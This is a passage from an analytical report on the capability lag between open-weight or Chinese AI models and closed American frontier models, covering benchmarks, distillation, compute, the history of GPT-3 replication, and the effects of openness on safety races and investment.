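| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined | January 2023–October 2025 | About 3 months |
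| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined | January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| *How far behind are open models* | Nine public benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Eight private benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 8–10 months |
| CAISI, reported by Digital Watch | Overall capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI | Cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
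| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyberattacks | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. That is longer than the lag for open-weight models over much of the same period, partly because the best open-weight models used to come from Meta, an American company.

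### Why benchmarks may flatter open models

The difference between scores on public and private benchmarks is the best evidence that open models' scores overstate their ability. If a benchmark's questions are on the internet, a developer can train a model on them by accident, or train it on similar questions until its score rises. Closed developers can do this too, but Epoch AI thinks open developers probably do it more. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Nathan Lambert (2026) mentions many complaints that Alibaba had tuned Qwen 3.5 to do well on benchmarks. He has built open models and is one of their best-known advocates, so he has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

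Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can mark. Closed developers have more business customers, so they see more of the untidy work that companies want done. *How far behind are open models* speculates that the gap in such work is larger than even the private benchmarks suggest.

The lag also leaves out models that closed labs haven't released. If a lab uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, an open model that trails the public release by four months is seven months behind the lab's internal use.

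Other errors make open models look further behind than they are. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts to keep their questions private, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. AISI says it probably underestimated open models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which may have helped its own scores. These errors could explain part of the difference between public and private benchmarks, but probably not all of it. Six to eight months is a reasonable estimate for the general lag in the first half of 2026.

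### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3 narrowed the gap. Besides leading in web programming, it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a general text ranking by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In February, Lambert thought the gap was holding steady at about six months. After K3's release, judging from early results, Lambert estimated that it had shrunk to about three to five months.

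The gap in cyber capabilities was still wide. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models ran their own code on the target, the most serious outcome, for about 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did so for none.

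On AISI's simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven. The evaluators didn't convert these results into a lag in months, and they ran only a few tests on K3.

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October. According to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, it is K3 with more post-training, and it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. It scored 92.7% on a computer-aided design test, a few points behind both. news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* noted that all these results came from Moonshot and that nobody had checked them independently. If they hold up, Moonshot has almost no lag on some programming tasks, but they don't show how far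 behind it is in general.

### Labs that release weights and labs that receive them

All these lags are for labs that release weights, so they don't measure the progress of labs that receive them, which is what Proposition B is about. For example, Moonshot would be as close to the frontier as it is now even if every company that has built on Kimi stopped using it tomorrow.

The lag also depends on which companies choose to release their weights. OpenAI, which isn't short of chips, could cut the lag to zero by releasing the weights of its best model. If Moonshot stopped releasing weights, the lag would grow even if its models were as good as ever. Companies do change their policies on this. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how Meta argued for open models in 2024 and later moved towards closed ones, while Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after the success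 of DeepSeek-R1.

To test proposition B, researchers would need to know how far the receiving lab is behind the frontier and how far behind it would have been without the release. Suppose the best open model is four months behind and a start-up spends three months adapting it. If the adaptation adds nothing to the model's general ability, the start-up ends up seven months behind. If it would have been two years behind using only its own chips, the release saved it 17 months. If it could have been eight months behind by training on a closed model's outputs, the release saved it one month.

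A small lag makes releases more useful to receiving labs, because they start from a better model. But it supports proposition B only if there is also evidence that these labs used the weights and had no equally good alternative.

### Why the releasing labs keep up

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Anson Ho, who wrote the analysis, points out that a method helps labs with few chips catch up only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders. If a new technique makes everyone's training twice as efficient, a tenfold gap in computing stays tenfold.

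Reusing another lab's weights passes this test, because the leaders gain little from models worse than their own. But it can't explain much of K3's strength, because Moonshot had no open model of K3's size to start from. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, while DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion and GLM-5.2 has 753 billion (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Other labs' weights may still have helped with Moonshot's research, since Lambert notes that both Chinese and American researchers have run their experiments on Llama and later on Qwen.

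### Distillation and the accusations

In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens this way. About 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, so if the 100 billion estimate is right, MiniMax had more than enough data for distillation. The White House has since accused Moonshot of distilling a closed model to make K3, and in September three American security agencies accused six Chinese developers of distillation more broadly.

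DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's answers, which gives some idea of what distillation can do. The scores for the models based on Qwen2.5 are the percentages of questions they answered correctly on AIME and MATH, which test mathematics, and GPQA, which tests science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
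| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion model scored nearly as high as R1 on MATH but about a third lower on each of the other two tests. Distillation can therefore look extremely or only moderately effective, depending on the benchmark. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a lab match a broad range of abilities with several times less compute, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it.

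Moonshot credits its own engineering for K3's strength, and Lambert thinks distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". Dean Ball, who supports open models but works at OpenAI, also doubts that distillation explains K3's strength. His view is more persuasive because OpenAI would gain from attributing K3's success to copying.

There are technical reasons to agree with them. A model learns much of its skill at long tasks through reinforcement learning, and a lab has to build its own exercises and pay for its own training runs. Distillation is most useful late in development. Sequoia Capital argues that it shortens the expensive step from a strong base model to a near-frontier one, so it could supply a small part of a model's ability and still account for much of its advantage over other open models.

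The Decoder raised the possibility that distillation explains K3's weakness at cyberattacks. If Claude and GPT models refuse to write exploits for the public, a model trained on their answers would see few examples. But K3 could also be weak because Moonshot trained it less on security work.

Dario Amodei takes the strongest position on distillation among the people discussed here. In a statement Anthropic published in July, he says that many of the companies distilling models release open weights, but that this is "far less relevant" than their backing by an authoritarian state that wants to overtake the United States. His company is the alleged victim and competes with the labs he accuses. The claim about state backing matters for policy, but it doesn't show how much of K3's ability came from Claude.

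### Published research, cheaper training and chips

Published research is easier to trace than distillation. In late 2024, academics introduced Gated DeltaNet, an alternative to the usual way models keep track of earlier text. Moonshot developed a related method and used it in K3, and Alibaba and Nvidia have used similar designs, according to Lambert. The idea went from a research paper to a model near the frontier in less than two years, and nobody needed another lab's weights to use it.

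Labs can also copy an idea after seeing that it works. OpenAI didn't publish the method behind o1, the first reasoning model, but several labs produced their own versions within months of its release. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that o1 took about ten times as many.

Ho doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. A lab that learns a competitor's method on the day of release still has to run its own training, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't removed their need to experiment. Leaders can also copy their competitors, especially those that publish their models.

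Epoch's figures show that training a model of similar capability now takes less compute. Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, while GPT-5 took about 11 times as many, 6.6 × 10²⁵, by a speculative estimate. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the ECI, against GPT-5's 150.0. Better algorithms, better data and distillation could each have contributed, but the compute totals don't show how much each did.

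Comparing labs by the number of chips they own can also overstate the smaller lab's disadvantage. Chinese labs have had fewer customers to serve, so they can use a larger share of their chips for training. As an invented example, suppose a closed lab has a million chips and uses 60% of them to serve customers, leaving 400,000 for research and training. A smaller lab with 100,000 chips uses 20% for customers and keeps 80,000. The gap in chips for research and training is fivefold instead of tenfold. If distillation cuts the compute the smaller lab needs to a third, the remaining gap is less than twofold. Several partial advantages like these could together produce a lag of months instead of years.

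Some labs also have more chips than export controls were meant to allow. Amodei blames smuggling and says China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Lambert has also heard that Chinese labs have meaningful training capacity because they get around the controls. Washington's November rule against renting chips through third countries suggests that US officials think renting matters. Nobody has published a reliable count of these chips, so they could explain either a modest part of the catch-up or most of it.

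Distillation, chips and the labs' own research therefore all explain how close Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu are to the frontier more plausibly than reuse of weights does. There isn't enough evidence to rank these three explanations with any confidence. K3's size and new architecture are evidence for research and chips, but the lag of a few months is consistent with all three, since a lab can't distil or imitate a model before it comes out.

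### How models like GPT-3 spread

The best historical comparison is with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020 and kept closed. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier studied how similar models spread. He searched a database of AI systems for language models trained with at least 10²³ operations, left out those that used only part of their network at a time, and asked a founder of EleutherAI, a group that tried to replicate GPT-3, about other attempts. He then examined nine models in detail, including GPT-3.

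Seven months after GPT-3's publication, DeepMind, a rich lab, had a better model, Gopher. Outsiders waited 23 months before they could download the weights of a model as good as GPT-3. Meta published those weights in May 2022 with OPT-175B, which was also the first successful deliberate attempt to replicate GPT-3.

In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier (2022) distinguishes several ways for a developer to get a model like GPT-3. It could download a published one, deliberately replicate GPT-3, or do "incremental research", which meant changing known methods somewhat and training a similar model of its own. Cottier reports that incremental research was the main route until May 2022, and that none of the resulting models was public. After OPT-175B was released, the main route was to use its published weights.

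In *The replication and emulation of GPT-3*, Cottier (2022) found that lack of compute was the biggest obstacle to building similar models, followed by a shortage of expertise. Open-source software made the work easier, and the publicity around GPT-3 persuaded others that it was worth doing. Cottier also thought that OpenAI and DeepMind had slowed the spread of these models considerably by waiting to publish their papers on GPT-3 and Gopher. Replication became much cheaper over two years as chips improved and more information came out, but only well-funded companies and large collaborations managed it.

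This history supports a limited form of proposition B. Publishing OPT-175B gave a GPT-3-class model to people who could never have trained one. By then GPT-3 was two years old, so the release did not put them at the frontier. Comparable open weights now follow closed models much sooner, and a developer who downloads K3 starts much closer to the best closed models. But compute still limits what most developers can do next, as it did in 2022.

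### What openness does to the race

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers what happens when developers share their source code, their science or information about their capabilities. Bostrom expected mostly good effects in the short term, because more people could use the technology. His main concern was that sharing would help followers keep up around the time very advanced AI arrives, so the leader would have a smaller lead and less freedom to slow down for safety.

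A lab that is ten months ahead can spend six months making a new model safe and still be first. If openness cuts its lead to four months, the lab would lose its lead by doing the same work, so it may decide to skip some of it. Bostrom still thought sharing safety methods was probably good at any stage.

He wrote before companies routinely published large language models, and his argument covers scientific papers as well as weights. If followers keep up mainly through distillation, research and chips, withholding weights would restore only part of the leader's advantage. The lag also gives people outside the labs time to prepare. AISI sees the months before open models catch up in cyberattack capability as time for defenders to fix their systems, and a narrower gap gives them less of it.

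Ball thinks open weights slow the frontier down. In a post about K3 that Lambert quotes, he called them "inherently decelerationist" and wondered why people who want faster AI progress welcome them. Lambert agrees with the economics. Cheap open models reduce what closed labs can charge, which leaves less profit to spend on the next model. Investors also expect closed labs to be worth less in the long run, so the labs have a harder time raising money.

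The size of the effect depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose a closed lab charges $5 per million tokens and spends $2 on running the model, leaving $3 for research. If competition from open models pushes the price down to $4, only $2 is left. The lab then has to sell 50% more tokens to keep the same research budget.

Lambert welcomes the slowdown. He thinks it gives society more time to deal with new capabilities, leaves less power with a few companies, and spreads AI through the economy by lowering its price. He also doubts that the effect is strong enough to keep OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. Leaders can also copy from open labs, as Ho points out. If Moonshot's published methods make Anthropic's training cheaper, Anthropic can make the same progress with less money.

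Ball's slowdown wouldn't solve Bostrom's problem. If open weights slow every lab's progress, society would have more time before each new capability arrives. But if the second lab is still only four months behind, the leader can't delay six months to be careful without losing its lead.

### Investment and revenue in 2026

Closed labs' revenue has not suffered. If open weights were already depriving frontier labs of money, both that revenue and spending on data centres should have suffered. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of more than $65 billion by August, largely from coding and similar work. Menlo's survey also found that businesses used about 12 times as many closed-model tokens in September as a year earlier.

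Spending on data centres also kept growing through more than a year of strong, cheap open models. DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors in January 2025, but by April 2026 the American build-out was larger than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak, according to Epoch AI.

Most of this evidence predates K3, though, and Cloutier and colleagues argue that K3 and GLM-5.3 are the first open models able to do much of the work that earned Anthropic its money. They say R1 did hardly any valuable work. The few figures from after K3's release are less favorable to the closed labs. Spending on tokens by companies on Ramp barely grew in August and September, and the average price fell by a fifth in October. This is what we would expect if Ball is right, although cheaper chips and competition among closed labs could also explain it.

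Investors have also put money into the labs that publish weights. Zhipu was worth $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 and about $65 billion by mid-July, according to CAISI, although its 2025 revenue was $105 million. Moonshot completed a funding round in October at a valuation of about $50 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in the-geek.ru's *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The labs will spend some of that money on chips and training, which offsets part of any loss of investment in closed labs.

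So far, open weights have not caused a visible fall in frontier investment. They may still have reduced it, since nobody knows how much OpenAI and Anthropic would have raised without open-weight competitors. A better test will be whether the closed labs can maintain their prices and keep raising money in 2027, after a full year of competition from models as strong as K3.
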